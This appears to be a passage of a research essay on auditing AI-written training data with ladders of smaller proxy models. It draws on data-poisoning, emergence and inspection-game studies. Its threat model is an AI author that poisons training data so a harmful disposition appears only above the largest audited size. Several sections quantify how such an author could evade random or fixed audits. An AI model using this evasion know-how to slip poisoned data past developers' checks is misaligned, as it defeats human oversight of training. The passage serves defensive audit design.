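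The change from unlearned to learned can also be inconsistent. *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen models on reasoning examples that were either easy or hard for a model to predict. Small models could not use the hard examples effectively, while larger ones consistently benefited from them. At 7 billion parameters, the hard examples helped at some checkpoints and not at others. An auditor whose proxy model fell in that transitional range could reach different verdicts at different checkpoints.

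### When small models do show the effect

Direct studies of contamination give mixed support for one possible inference from the capacity argument, that small proxies generally miss what contaminated data do to a large model.

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open models of 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Their three datasets each had 5,000 examples, of which at most 2% were harmful. On average, fine-tuning increased misbehaviour more in larger models. After five passes through the data, this trend was statistically significant for the datasets on harmful requests and political bias. The trend was in the same direction for the dataset on insecure code, but could have been due to chance ($p = 0.13$).

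Every model in this experiment could train on the same number of harmful examples, so that number does not explain the trend. Bowen and colleagues suggest that larger models may learn more from each example, or that fine-tuning may remove their earlier safety training more easily. The small models did change, so a small proxy would usually have given some warning but understated the problem.

Gemma-2 appears to be an exception, because its larger versions were less affected than its smaller ones. This pattern was fairly clear for harmful requests and political bias but not for insecure code. Bowen and colleagues say distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one, might explain the pattern. They add that the 2-billion-parameter version was more vulnerable than other models of its size, so the small model may be the unusual one. An auditor who used a small Gemma-2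 model as a proxy would have overestimated the danger to a larger one, so auditors can't correct every small-model result upwards by a standard amount.

More recent evidence comes from pretraining. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data with a small contaminated share. They measured how strongly each model preferred one of two competing companies or products, first in the base models, which had only been pretrained, and again after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. The instruction-tuning data was uncontaminated. The table gives the shift in preference, in percentage points, relative to a clean model of the same size.

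| Parameters | Base model, 0.001% share | Base model, 0.1% share | After instruction tuning, 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

At a 0.1% share, the effect on base models hardly depended on size. A forecast based on the smallest model's shift would have been almost exactly right for the largest model, which was 20 times its size. At a 0.001% share, the same forecast would have been too low by a factor of nearly four. After instruction tuning, it would have been too high, because the smallest model kept about 40% of its original shift and the two largest kept less than 15%. The direction of the error thus depended on the share and on the stage of training tested.

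The rise at the 0.001% share could be due to model size, the number of contaminated tokens, or both. Graf and colleagues trained every model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the largest model's training data contained 20 times as many contaminated tokens as the smallest's. Most proxy audits would have the same ambiguity, because they also train smaller models on fewer tokens. A 1.3-billion-parameter model is still very small, so the flat trend at the 0.1% share may not continue to the sizes that developers deploy.

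These results may be consistent with those of Gu and colleagues, whose small models learned nothing at a 20% share, because that share was divided among 320,000 people. Each biography made up only about 0.00006% of the training tokens. A single preference with a 0.001% share appears about 16 times as often and takes far less information to store, so by the capacity argument, small models should pick it up. The comparison is loose, because recalling a fact exactly is harder than favouring one company. Still, it suggests that proxies are better at revealing a simple, general bias than an effect that depends on many separate pieces of knowledge.

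### What separates a proxy from the full run

Model size is only one of the differences that can make an effect appear in one run and not in another. An auditor has to keep track of at least six:

- Size determines how much capacity is left for rare material once the model has learned the common material, and how much the two interfere.
- Share determines how strongly a source competes for that capacity, and it changes if the developer removes or adds another source.
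- Dose matters if an effect needs a certain number of examples, which a proxy trained on fewer tokens may not see.
- Training length affects how much a model learns and how much it forgets, and some effects appear only late in a run.
- The seed can make two otherwise identical runs give different results by chance.
- The particular starting weights matter if an effect depends on the exact model that the training begins from. A proxy of another size cannot share them.

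In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) tested several of these differences by training models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on data containing the same inserted passages, biographies and test questions. At the same dose, the 8-billion-parameter model memorized the material less well when it trained on 500 billion tokens than when it trained on 100 billion. At 500 billion tokens, it needed fewer repetitions than the smaller model to memorize the material. A 1-billion-parameter model that was given the material only in the first quarter of training had forgotten it by the end.

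If a proxy with fewer parameters and fewer tokens shows no effect, the auditor can't tell whether size, dose or training length is responsible. These differences also don't all bias the forecast in the same direction. In the experiment by Wei and colleagues, a smaller model memorized less, while a smaller corpus with the same dose led to more memorization, so the errors might partly cancel in one audit and add up in another.

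Naturally occurring thresholds show that a proxy can miss an effect, but none of this evidence shows that a data author could place a threshold at will. Gu and colleagues controlled an artificial and very uniform dataset, and they found its thresholds by training models on both sides of them. They did not choose a critical size in advance and then produce data to match it. These experiments leave open whether an author could predict the position of a threshold in a large model without training that model.

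The author would have to predict the threshold precisely enough to place it between the largest proxy size and the full size. The 95% interval for the size of GPT-4 spans a factor of about 40, which is wider than even a tenfold gap between those sizes. An author who controlled the data would know more than someone studying a finished model from outside, and could perhaps predict more precisely. It would still have to predict how its data compete with every other source in the mixture, including any the developer may add or remove later.

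## What does a sweep over several model sizes add?

With proxies of several sizes, an auditor can see whether an effect grows, shrinks or stays level as models get larger, and can extend that trend to the full size. With a single proxy, the auditor has only one score per behaviour test and has to guess how it will change with size. The extra sizes add little to the cost, but they help only if the effect leaves some trace at a size the developer can afford. In the experiments by Gu and colleagues, the biographies left almost no trace in models below the critical size.

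### The protocol

Researchers call such a series of proxies a model ladder, and each size a rung. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, built one to forecast the benchmark scores of two target models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained models of four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, for four different lengths each, which made 16 runs. All had the same architecture and data mixture as the targets. Together they used less than 1% of the targets' combined compute.

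For each benchmark, Bhagia and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts the loss on the correct answers from the number of parameters $N$ and tokens $D$,

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

and an S-shaped curve that converts this loss into accuracy. On four of the eight benchmarks, the forecasts for both targets were within 2 percentage points of the true accuracy. The average error over all eight was about 4 points. When they tried to predict accuracy directly from size and tokens, without the loss in between, the average error was above 30 points. Forecasts also tended to be worse on benchmarks where the scores fluctuated from one checkpoint to the next.

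An audit can copy most of this by keeping the architecture and the share of every source the same at each size, and by training models from several seeds. It also needs a matched control at every size, trained without the AI-written data. Deleting those data would shorten the run and raise the share of every other source, so the auditor should replace them with the same number of tokens on similar subjects from a source the developer trusts. If no such text exists, the auditor can't fully separate the effect of who wrote the data from the effect of their subject matter.

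For each behaviour test, let $d(N)$ be the average score of the models trained with the AI-written data minus the average score of the controls, at size $N$. The auditor fits a curve to $d(N)$ and extends it to the full model size. The auditor uses the difference because many behaviours change with model size whatever the data, and a trend in the raw scores would mix those changes with the effect of the AI-written data.

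Training each size for several lengths, as Bhagia and colleagues did, would also help separate the effect of model size from the effects of dose and training length. Their longest runs used ten times as many tokens as their shortest. Together, the three shorter runs at each size add only 80% to the compute of the longest one.

A serious objection to using a ladder on data at all is that an audit changes the data, so loss can no longer stand in for capability. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) rely on the finding that models with equal loss have about equal capabilities, whatever their size or architecture, as long as the training data stay the same. They call this dependence on fixed data perhaps the most important limitation of small-scale experiments. An auditor can instead run the behaviour tests on every proxy, but then the test scores have to follow a regular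 trend across model sizes. Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier finding that as few as 39% of benchmark tasks scale reliably.

### What the ladder costs

Suppose that each rung has half the parameters of the one above it and trains on half as many tokens. Compute then falls fourfold with each step down. If the top rung uses $C_{\text{top}}$, the whole ladder uses

$$C_{\text{top}}\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{16} + \dots\right) \le \frac{4}{3}\, C_{\text{top}},$$

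however many rungs it has. With a top proxy at 1/10 of full size, that is at most 1.33% of the full run's compute. A control at every size doubles this to about 2.7%, and three seeds of everything bring it to 8%.

Wider spacing is cheaper still, and it makes the trend easier to measure. Suppose that $d(N)$ follows a straight line when plotted against $x = \log_2 N$, that the ladder has $k$ rungs, and that the measurement on each has the same standard error $\sigma_d$. The standard error of the forecast at the full size $x^*$ is then

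$$\sigma_d \sqrt{\frac{1}{k} + \frac{(x^* - \bar{x})^2}{\sum_j (x_j - \bar{x})^2}},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average of the rungs' positions. Take a seed noise of 2 points, which is at the high end of what Magnusson and colleagues found on benchmarks, with one model and one control per rung, so that $\sigma_d \approx 2.8$. For four rungs and a top proxy at 1/10 of full size, the forecast has a standard error of 6.3 points if the sizes double and 4.2 points if they quadruple. However, the smallest model on the wider ladder is 1/640 of full size, instead of 1/80, and may be too weak for many behaviour tests.

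Lourie and colleagues likewise expect a few well-separated sizes to be far more informative than many close together. They also fitted the same kind of curve to separate samples of 128 runs, with models of 4 million to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed near those sizes but diverged at larger ones. Extrapolation worked across about one order of magnitude. Beyond that, the forecast depended mostly on the estimated loss of an infinitely large model, which varied widely between samples.

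The smaller models in the sweep also need careful tuning, because unsuitable settings can distort the curve. Lourie and colleagues saw no scaling law when they tried 4 combinations of settings per model size, but the law was clear with 64 and accurate with 256. Fewer settings work well for small models. Only 7.9% of the combinations came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. This is less of a problem for a frontier developer, whose smallest useful proxy would be much larger than 4 million parameters and who has probably worked out how settings should change with size. Tuning small models also takes relatively little compute, since one run at 1 billion parameters uses as much as 1,024 runs at 34 million.

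### Trends and jumps

A trend across several model sizes can predict a larger model's result better than the smallest model alone, as Graf and colleagues' experiment on preferences between companies shows. At a 0.001% share, the contaminated data shifted preferences by 3.0, 4.7 and 6.5 points in their three smallest base models. A straight line through those results, plotted against the logarithm of model size, predicts a shift of about 10 points at 1.3 billion parameters. The actual shift was 11.2, much closer to the line's prediction than to the smallest model's 3.0. After instruction tuning, at the 0.1% share, the effect shrank with size. The same method predicts a shift of 1.8 points for the largest model. The actual shift was 2.6, again much closer to the prediction than to the smallest model's 7.4.

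This is one experiment with small models, and the line is off by about 2 points for the 709-million-parameter model in both cases. Extrapolating from several sizes also did not improve the choice of datasets in *DataDecide*. The two results are compatible. If most datasets keep their order as models grow, as they seem to have done in *DataDecide*, a trend can't improve the ranking much, and fitting it adds noise. But an audit has to estimate how strong an effect will be, and the slope matters more for that than for ranking datasets.

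A sweep over several model sizes makes evasion harder if effects change gradually with size. A single proxy model tests for an effect at only one size. To pass a sweep, the effect must show no clear difference from the control at any size tested, and its trend across those sizes must not extrapolate to a worrying level at full size.

Extrapolation cannot reveal a jump that occurs above the largest proxy size and leaves no trace below it. If $d(N)$ is zero on every rung, the best-fitting curve is flat at zero, however many rungs or seeds the auditor adds. Bhagia and colleagues mention a natural example. Models can answer a multiple-choice question either by assigning the highest probability to the text of the right answer or by naming its letter. The first method gives useful scores at all their sizes, but the ability to name the right letter appears only at several billion parameters. Their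 largest ladder model had 1.3 billion, so testing the ladder on letters alone would have shown only guessing.

Here the auditor could use the other way of asking, or fit the trend across model sizes to losses, which Khaddaj and colleagues found informative even in proxy models that performed at chance. This will not always help. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) still saw abrupt improvement on two standard benchmarks when they measured the probability of the correct answer.

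### When seeds disagree

A jump between two model sizes may also be due to the choice of random seeds. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds at each model size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, with some models generalizing well to the longer numbers and others failing, although all had the same data and settings.

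As the models grew, the most common result changed abruptly from failure to success, but the fraction of models that got at least 20% of the answers right mostly rose gradually. An auditor who trained one model per size would therefore see a jump at a size that depended on luck, even though the odds of success rose steadily. The successful and failed models still formed separate clusters when measured by loss instead of accuracy.

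There was also a real threshold, at a smaller model size. In the smallest models every seed failed. The second cluster then appeared suddenly, at three layers when Zhao and colleagues varied the depth and at two attention heads per layer when they varied the width. (An attention head is a component that selects which earlier tokens the model uses.) They take this to be the minimum capacity for the task. A ladder with many seeds could therefore detect an effect at sizes well below those where most models show it, but not below that minimum.

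*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same variation in ordinary language models, using the public Pythia models, which come in several sizes with ten seeds each. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten seeds learned to complete a repeated sequence of numbers. At smaller sizes, some seeds never learned to do this, and the rest learned later in training on average. The ability appeared when a model learned certain attention patterns, and copying these patterns from a later checkpoint into an earlier one recovered most of the ability. The skills tested were elementary, and the models had fewer than 1 billion parameters.

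Another experiment by Zhao and colleagues measured something closer to a disposition. They trained models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both the correct English rule and a simpler rule about word order. They then used new sentences to test which rule each model had adopted. With six layers, models trained from most seeds always followed the correct rule, while those from some seeds never did. Three-layer models applied neither rule consistently and scored around 70%. In an audit too, the training examples don't settle how the model will behave in a new situation, and the seed can decide it.

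Some effects vary more between seeds than others. The threshold for the biographies varied little, but few models developed emergent misalignment consistently. An auditor can't know in advance how much a hidden effect will vary, and so should plan for variation.

If a fraction $p$ of runs at some size shows the effect, the probability that at least one of $n$ runs does is $1 - (1-p)^n$. For a detection probability of 90%, the auditor needs

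$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.1}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

| Fraction of runs that show the effect | Seeds for a 90% chance of seeing it once |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 |
| 25% | 9 |
| 10% | 22 |
| 5% | 45 |
| 1% | 230 |

Three seeds, a common number in research, would reveal an effect with $p = 10\%$ only 27% of the time. But running 22 seeds at 1/10 of full size uses 22% of the full run's compute, or 44% if each seed has a control. At 1/40 of full size, 22 seeds use only 1.4% without controls.

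More seeds bring more false alarms, just as more tests do. If each harmless run has a 1% chance of a false alarm, 22 runs produce at least one about 20% of the time. The auditor can reduce this risk by looking for a clear second cluster of scores instead of a single high score, and by checking whether the controls show the same cluster. Averages are a poor summary here. If 2 of 22 runs shift by 60 points and the others don't shift at all, the mean moves by only about 5 points, which looks like a weak effect common to all of them.

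A rare effect can be easier to find in smaller models because they take much less compute to train. Halving the model size allows four times as many runs with the same compute. As long as the fraction of affected runs falls by less than a factor of four with each halving, the auditor can expect more affected runs per unit of compute from the smaller models. Suppose the fractions are 40%, 20%, 10% and 5% at four model sizes, each half the size of the one before. With equal compute for each size, the auditor can train 1, 4, 16 and 64 models, and the chance that none shows the effect is about 0.2%. If the auditor instead used all of that compute to train four models of the largest size, the chance of missing the effect would be 13%.

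This allocation is risky because the minimum capacity for the effect may lie just below the largest model size. In that case, the 84 smaller models would not show the effect, and the single large one would fail to show it 60% of the time. A cautious auditor would keep several seeds at the largest size and use a smaller part of the budget for many seeds at smaller sizes.

An average can also fall before it rises. In a counting task, Zhao and colleagues found that average accuracy fell and then recovered as models became wider, because the fraction of successful runs followed that pattern, even though the successful models kept improving. An auditor who fitted a straight line to the first few sizes would have concluded that the ability was disappearing. It is safer to fit the fraction of affected runs and the strength of the effect in those runs separately.

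Even a perfect sweep would then predict only the probability of the effect, because the full-size run is a single random draw. If 30% of full-size models would show the effect, the developer has to decide whether to accept that risk and train the model.

### Enriched proxies

The auditor can also train enriched proxies, whose training mixture has a higher share of AI-written data than the full run's. If smaller models need a larger share to learn the same material, as the critical-share law states, a small enriched proxy may show an effect that normally needs a large model.

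With the exponent Gu and colleagues measured, a proxy $s$ times smaller than the full model needs a share $s^{1.152}$ times higher. If a source makes up 0.5% of the full dataset, a proxy one-tenth the size of the full model would need a share 14 times higher, or 7%.

This corresponds roughly to leaving the dose unchanged. If the full run has $D$ tokens and the source has share $r$, it contains $rD$ tokens. A proxy that trains on $D/s$ tokens at the enriched share sees

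$$r s^{1.152} \times \frac{D}{s} = rD\, s^{0.152}$$

of them, which is 1.4 times the whole source when $s = 10$. The auditor therefore trains on the entire AI-written source, with some repetition, and shrinks everything else. Compute stays the same because the total number of tokens does. But a source that already makes up 20% of the data can't become 14 times larger, so enrichment works best for small sources, the ones that ordinary small proxies tend to miss.

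Gu and colleagues tested a related method for helping models learn from small sources. They trained on a random subset of the source but kept its total share of the mixture the same, so each remaining fact appeared more often, and the models memorized significantly more biographies. An auditor could do the same without changing the rest of the mixture. This method would fail if the effect depended on many documents together, or on documents left out of the subset.

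Zhao and colleagues come closest to direct evidence that raising a data type's share of the training mixture can substitute for using a larger model. They took a Qwen model with 500 million parameters, reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values 80 times to imitate separate runs, and continued training on a mixture of news and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. When the questions made up 5% of the mixture, nearly all the models failed to answer in the right format. At 10% the models split into two clusters, and above 20% they all used the right format. A model with 1.5 billion parameters did so consistently at 10%, so tripling the size had much the same effect as raising the share.

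That was still a skill, but the results of Graf and colleagues allow a rough check for something like a disposition. With the share raised from 0.001% to 0.1%, their smallest model shifted by 18.6 points, while the model 20 times larger shifted by 11.2 points at the original share. Enrichment therefore made the effect much easier to see, but it overshot the larger model's shift. This isn't surprising, because the share was raised 100-fold and the law predicts that about 32-fold would have been enough. Nobody appears to have tested whether enrichment by the predicted factor reproduces a larger model's dispositions.

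An enriched proxy can also miss a harmful effect, so a negative result doesn't prove that the data are harmless. In the question-forming experiment, raising the share of sentences that favoured the correct rule made models more likely to adopt it, but models trained from some seeds still followed the other rule when that share reached 100%. Enrichment also reduces the share of every other source, so it could hide an effect that depends on a combination of sources.

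False alarms are the more practical worry. A large dose of harmless text can change a small model. For example, a model trained mostly on sales conversations may start to sound like a salesperson. The control model therefore needs the same share of trusted text of a similar kind. Even then, a difference between the two models shows only that the audited data can produce the effect at the enriched share, not that it will in the full run.

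A better use of enrichment is to measure the critical share at several small sizes and extrapolate it to full size. Suppose the effect appears at a share of 6% in models at 1/30 of full size and at 1.7% in models at 1/10. These two results fit the measured exponent, and extrapolating with it gives a critical share of about 0.12% at full size. If the AI-written data make up 0.5%, an auditor would forecast that the full-size model will show the effect, although no proxy did at the normal share. An exponent of 1.0 would give an estimate of 0.17%, and 1.3 would give 0.09%, both below 0.5%, so the forecast would be the same. It would be much less certain for a source whose share was close to the estimate. Ten runs at each of the two sizes would use about 11% of the full run's compute, not counting controls and repeated seeds.

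This would let an auditor forecast a jump that appears only in models larger than the largest proxy, which extrapolating the ordinary scores cannot do. The forecast requires that dispositions have critical shares that follow a power law, and so far the evidence for such a law comes from work on factual knowledge.

### Fine-tuning as an early test

Snell and colleagues found another way to make an ability appear early, which was to fine-tune models on examples of the task. They tested checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, on four benchmarks. The 3-billion-parameter checkpoints scored at or near chance, while the larger models eventually did better. Fine-tuning made the improvement begin in weaker models, and using more examples made it begin in weaker models still.

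They used this shift to make forecasts. Let $E$ be the pretraining loss at which a model starts to do better than chance, and $n$ the number of fine-tuning examples. They fitted

$$E(n) = k\,(\log n)^{\alpha} + c$$

to the fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter checkpoints, where $k$, $\alpha$ and $c$ are constants, and extended the curve down to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt. This gives the loss at which a model would acquire the ability without fine-tuning. All four forecasts were within 0.1 nat of the true value.

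The forecasts did not reach far ahead. On MMLU and GSM8K (school mathematics problems), they worked with models that had used about a quarter of the compute at which the ability appeared. On CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) and CoLA (grammar), the models needed about half. Four times the compute means only twice the size, so with a top proxy at 1/3 of full size, a jump near full size would be out of range even on the two best benchmarks. Snell and colleagues also predicted that Llama 2 models would begin to solve a difficult set of programming problems at about 325 billion parameters, but they could not check this because the largest had 70 billion.

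One of their experiments resembles an audit. OpenLLaMA has two versions that differ only in their training data. Using only 3-billion-parameter checkpoints, Snell and colleagues correctly predicted which version would first do better than chance on MMLU. An auditor could fine-tune a proxy and its control on the same small set of examples of a suspected behaviour and compare how many each needs to adopt it. If the proxy trained on the AI-written data needs fewer, those data may have brought it closer to the behaviour.

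Such a test requires the auditor to know which behaviour to look for, because someone has to write the examples. The examples may also teach the behaviour so well that the proxy and its control both adopt it at once, and the difference between them disappears. Snell and colleagues do not know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the model or brings out an ability that was already there. They also warn that the method may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills. Sabotaging a long task would also require many skills.

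No published work appears to have extended this method to dispositions or to larger gaps in compute. Later research has instead tried to predict emergence from a model's internals. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small models that differed only in their random seed, and predicted when each would learn to continue repeated sequences. The predictor was an attention head that looks back at the previous token and forms before the ability appears. The models formed this head in almost exactly the same order as they acquired the ability, with a typical warning time of about 15% of training.

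In an artificial language where looking back one token was useful for other reasons, the same sign gave a false alarm in all ten runs in which the model could not acquire the ability. A stricter rule, based on more of the mechanism, gave no false alarms. Both rules require researchers to know the mechanism beforehand, and nobody has yet identified one that an auditor could use this way for a disposition such as dishonesty.

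## Does choosing the proxy size at random make evasion harder?

Drawing the proxy size at random does little to make evasion harder. An author that could make an effect emerge precisely between the largest proxy size and the full size would escape every draw. Against a less precise author, a random draw changes the chance of detection by only a few percentage points compared with a fixed size that costs about as much as the average draw, and sometimes the change favours the author. Randomising a run's other settings, such as the learning rate, is more useful. Random selection can also help a developer decide which datasets get an expensive audit, provided that the author has something to lose if exposed.

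### The inspection game

Game theorists have studied similar problems since the 1960s, when they began to analyse arms-control inspections. In an inspection game, an inspector with limited resources checks whether another party, the inspectee, follows rules that it has a reason to break. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, present this as an extension of statistical testing to cases where the inspectee can manipulate the inspector's data to conceal a violation.

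In the simplest version for a proxy audit, the author chooses a dataset whose hidden effect has critical size $K$. The auditor then draws a proxy size $S$ from any probability distribution that never exceeds the top proxy size $T$. The full model has size $N$. Suppose that every model of size $K$ or more shows the effect, and that the behaviour tests never miss it. The audit then detects the effect if $S \ge K$, and the effect appears in the full run if $K \le N$. The author succeeds when

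$$S < K \le N.$$

If the critical size $K$ is between $T$ and $N$, the detection rate $P(S \ge K)$ is zero for every distribution the auditor could choose, because the auditor never draws a size above $T$. An author that could set $K$ exactly would therefore need to know only the upper limit of the draw to succeed every time.

A lottery doesn't help below $T$ either. A proxy that always has size $T$ detects every effect with $K \le T$, while a lottery detects the same effect with probability $P(S \ge K)$, which is at most 1. A lottery's only possible advantage is lower average compute.

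The proof assumes that effects persist above their critical size. If an effect could be absent at one proxy size but present at the sizes around it, choosing the size at random would help, because the data author could not know which size to avoid. The auditor can get most of this benefit from a ladder of proxies in which the largest size is fixed and only the smaller sizes are random. Together, the smaller proxies add at most a third to the compute used by the largest.

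### Where random checks work

Random checks work well on public transport. In a model of ticket control by Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, a passenger either pays the fare $f$ or risks a fine $b$. If inspectors check a fraction $p$ of passengers, a fare dodger expects to pay $pb$, so the two choices cost the same when

$$p^* = \frac{f}{b}.$$

With a fare of 3 euros and a fine of 60, for example, checking one passenger in 20 is enough to remove the advantage of dodging. Avenhaus reports that Munich's figures roughly satisfied this formula, yet in 1997 the city treasurer complained that fines covered only about half the cost of the inspectors. One reason he suggests is that habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors in time, so the checks were not purely random.

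This works because any passenger might meet an inspector. Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013), in *Audit Games*, made the same assumption when they modelled a hospital that audits its employees' access to patient records. The defender can audit one of $n$ targets and chooses the probability $p_i$ of auditing each. It also sets a punishment $x$, which is costly to maintain because, for instance, a fearful workplace is less productive. An adversary who knows all this attacks the target with the highest expected gain,

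$$p_i\,(U_i^{a} - x) + (1 - p_i)\,U_i^{u},$$

where $U_i^{a}$ is the gain from target $i$ if the defender audits it, before punishment, and $U_i^{u}$ is the gain if not. Their main theorem shows that a computer can find a strategy as close to the defender's optimum as desired, in a time that grows only polynomially with the number of targets and the precision required. The defender can publish the strategy without weakening it, because the calculation already assumes that the adversary knows it. That would suit an audit whose author has read the audit's code.

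The proxy audit differs because the auditor cannot test some of its targets. If each range of critical sizes is a target, the auditor's budget forces $p_i = 0$ for any range above $T$, so the expected gain there is $U_i^{u}$ whatever the punishment. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) presents a later model in which the defender has several audit resources, each restricted to a subset of the targets. Proxies fit this model because a proxy of size $S$ covers only effects with critical sizes up to $S$. But randomizing among resources cannot protect a target that none of them covers.

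### When the author aims imperfectly

So far the author has been able to aim exactly, which no experiment has shown to be possible. Suppose instead that the author aims at the middle of the uncovered range, measured on a logarithmic scale, and misses by a normally distributed error. If the natural logarithm of the critical size has standard deviation $\sigma$, the probability of successful evasion is

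$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln(N/T)}{2\sigma}\right) - 1,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

The table gives this probability for three levels of precision. The numbers are invented for illustration, because nobody has measured $\sigma$ for an AI author. With $\sigma = 1$, about two thirds of attempts land within a factor of 2.7 of the target. The 95% interval in Gu and colleagues' estimate of GPT-4's size corresponds to a $\sigma$ of about 0.95, though estimating a model's size is a different task from placing a threshold.

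| Top proxy size | Share of full run's compute | Evasion, $\sigma = 0.5$ | Evasion, $\sigma = 1$ | Evasion, $\sigma = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 1% | 98% | 75% | 44% |
| 1/3 | 11% | 73% | 42% | 22% |
| 1/2 | 25% | 51% | 27% | 14% |

A larger proxy makes evasion harder at every level of precision. However, the audit detects only half of the failed attempts, because the error is just as likely to push the critical size above $N$, where the full model never shows the effect, as below $T$, where the audit finds it. With $\sigma = 1$, the audit therefore detects only about 12% of attempts with a proxy at 1/10 of full size, 29% at 1/3 and 36% at 1/2. An author whose effect failed to appear would remain undetected and could try again with the next dataset.

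Suppose the auditor tosses a coin to choose between proxy sizes of 1/10 and 1/3. This uses about 6.1% of the full run's compute on average, slightly less than the 6.25% used by a fixed proxy at 1/4. The author knows the two sizes and the odds, but not the result of the toss. With $\sigma = 1$, its best aim evades the coin-toss audit 56.5% of the time and the fixed proxy 51.2% of the time. If it also knew the result, it would evade the coin-toss audit 58.4% of the time. Hiding the result therefore lowers the evasion rate by about 2 points, which is less than the roughly 7 points added by splitting the compute so unevenly between the two sizes.

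With $\sigma = 1$, other lotteries do no better. To see this, suppose that the author ignores the lottery and aims as it would against the fixed proxy at 1/4. A draw that uses a fraction $c$ of the full run's compute has relative size $\sqrt{c}$, so the author evades it with probability

$$g(c) = \Phi(0.69) - \Phi\!\left(0.69 + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln c\right).$$

The line that touches this curve at $c = 1/16$ never rises above the curve between $c = 0$ and $c = 1$. The average of $g(c)$ over any lottery with mean compute $1/16$ is therefore at least $g(1/16)$, which is 51.2%, even if the lottery sometimes skips the audit. An author that adapted its aim to the lottery would do at least as well.

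The result depends on the author's precision, though. With $\sigma = 2$, the author evades the coin toss 32% of the time and the fixed proxy 27% of the time. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the order reverses, with 81% for the coin toss and 83% for the fixed proxy. A precise author nearly always lands inside a wide uncovered range, so narrowing that range even some of the time helps the auditor. But in all three cases the difference is about 5 points or less. Doubling the fixed proxy to half of full size would reduce evasion much more, from 51% to 27% when $\sigma = 1$, but would take four times the compute.

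### Settings other than size

Randomness is more promising for settings that the auditor can vary over their whole range. Wang and colleagues found that a slightly higher learning rate reversed the ranking of two ordinary datasets. Rankings were less sensitive to batch size, weight decay (which pulls parameters towards zero during training) and the number of tokens per parameter. If a small change of setting can reverse a result by accident, an audit with a single, known configuration covers little beyond that configuration.

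Suppose an effect stays hidden in a fraction $q$ of the configurations the auditor might use. If the auditor always uses the same one of these, and the author knows this, repeating the run will never reveal the effect. If the auditor instead draws $n$ configurations independently at random, the effect stays hidden in all of them with probability $q^n$, which is about 6% for $q = 1/2$ and four runs. Random choice helps much less when the effect depends little on the configuration. With $q = 0.95$, four runs still miss it 81% of the time, and if every proxy is too small to show the effect, then $q = 1$ and random choice doesn't help.

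An auditor who already trains several proxies to average out the noise between seeds can also give each one its own learning rate, data order and mixture with little extra compute. Each proxy then needs a control with the same settings, and at least one pair should use the settings planned for the full run.

The developer can randomize the full run too. If an effect depends on one particular seed or data order, it will probably not appear when the developer draws both after the author has finished. This adds almost no work, because the run needs a seed and an order anyway. Forethought similarly suggests giving defenders a structural advantage by letting them "move last". It also advises extra caution with data generated midway through training, when an attacker might have access to the partly trained model. At that stage the developer can no longer draw new starting weights without restarting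 the run, but can still change the order and mixture of the remaining data.

Randomizing the data mixture changes the critical size itself. If dispositions follow the law that Gu and colleagues measured for facts, doubling or halving a source's share moves its critical size by a factor of about 1.8. If the developer multiplies the AI-written source's share by a random factor between 1/2 and 2, and uses the new share in both the proxies and the full run, the critical size of the author's effect may fall below the largest proxy size, where the audit can detect the effect, or rise above the full model's size, where the effect does no harm.

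In the invented model, with a top proxy at 1/3 of full size and a very precise author ($\sigma = 0.3$), this lowers the probability of evasion from 93% to about 75%. For an author with $\sigma = 1$, the probability only falls from 42% to 40%, because the author's own error is already larger than the change the developer adds. The compute stays the same if the developer adjusts the other sources to keep the total tokens constant. The resulting mixture may be worse than the one the developer would have chosen, but this matters less when the source is small.

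### Audits that run only sometimes

A developer can also choose at random which datasets to audit. If it doesn't have enough compute to train a half-size proxy for every dataset, it might train one for a random quarter of them. This is a poor use of compute if the author doesn't mind being detected. With $\sigma = 1$, the author evades such an audit about 75% of the time, compared with 51% when the developer uses the same average compute to train a quarter-size proxy for every dataset. Occasional audits become worthwhile when the author has a lot to lose from being detected.

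Avenhaus gives the condition under which inspections deter. Let $d$ be the inspectee's gain from an undetected violation, $b$ its loss from a detected one and $\beta$ the probability that an inspection misses a violation. The inspectee keeps to the rules if

$$\beta < \frac{1}{1 + d/b},$$

or equivalently if the detection rate $1-\beta$ exceeds $d/(b+d)$. When the loss equals the gain, the inspector needs a detection rate above 50%. When the loss is nine times the gain, 10% is enough.

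False alarms raise this threshold, because they also punish an inspectee that has done nothing wrong. If inspections raise a false alarm with probability $\alpha$, and each one costs an innocent inspectee $f$, the detection rate has to exceed

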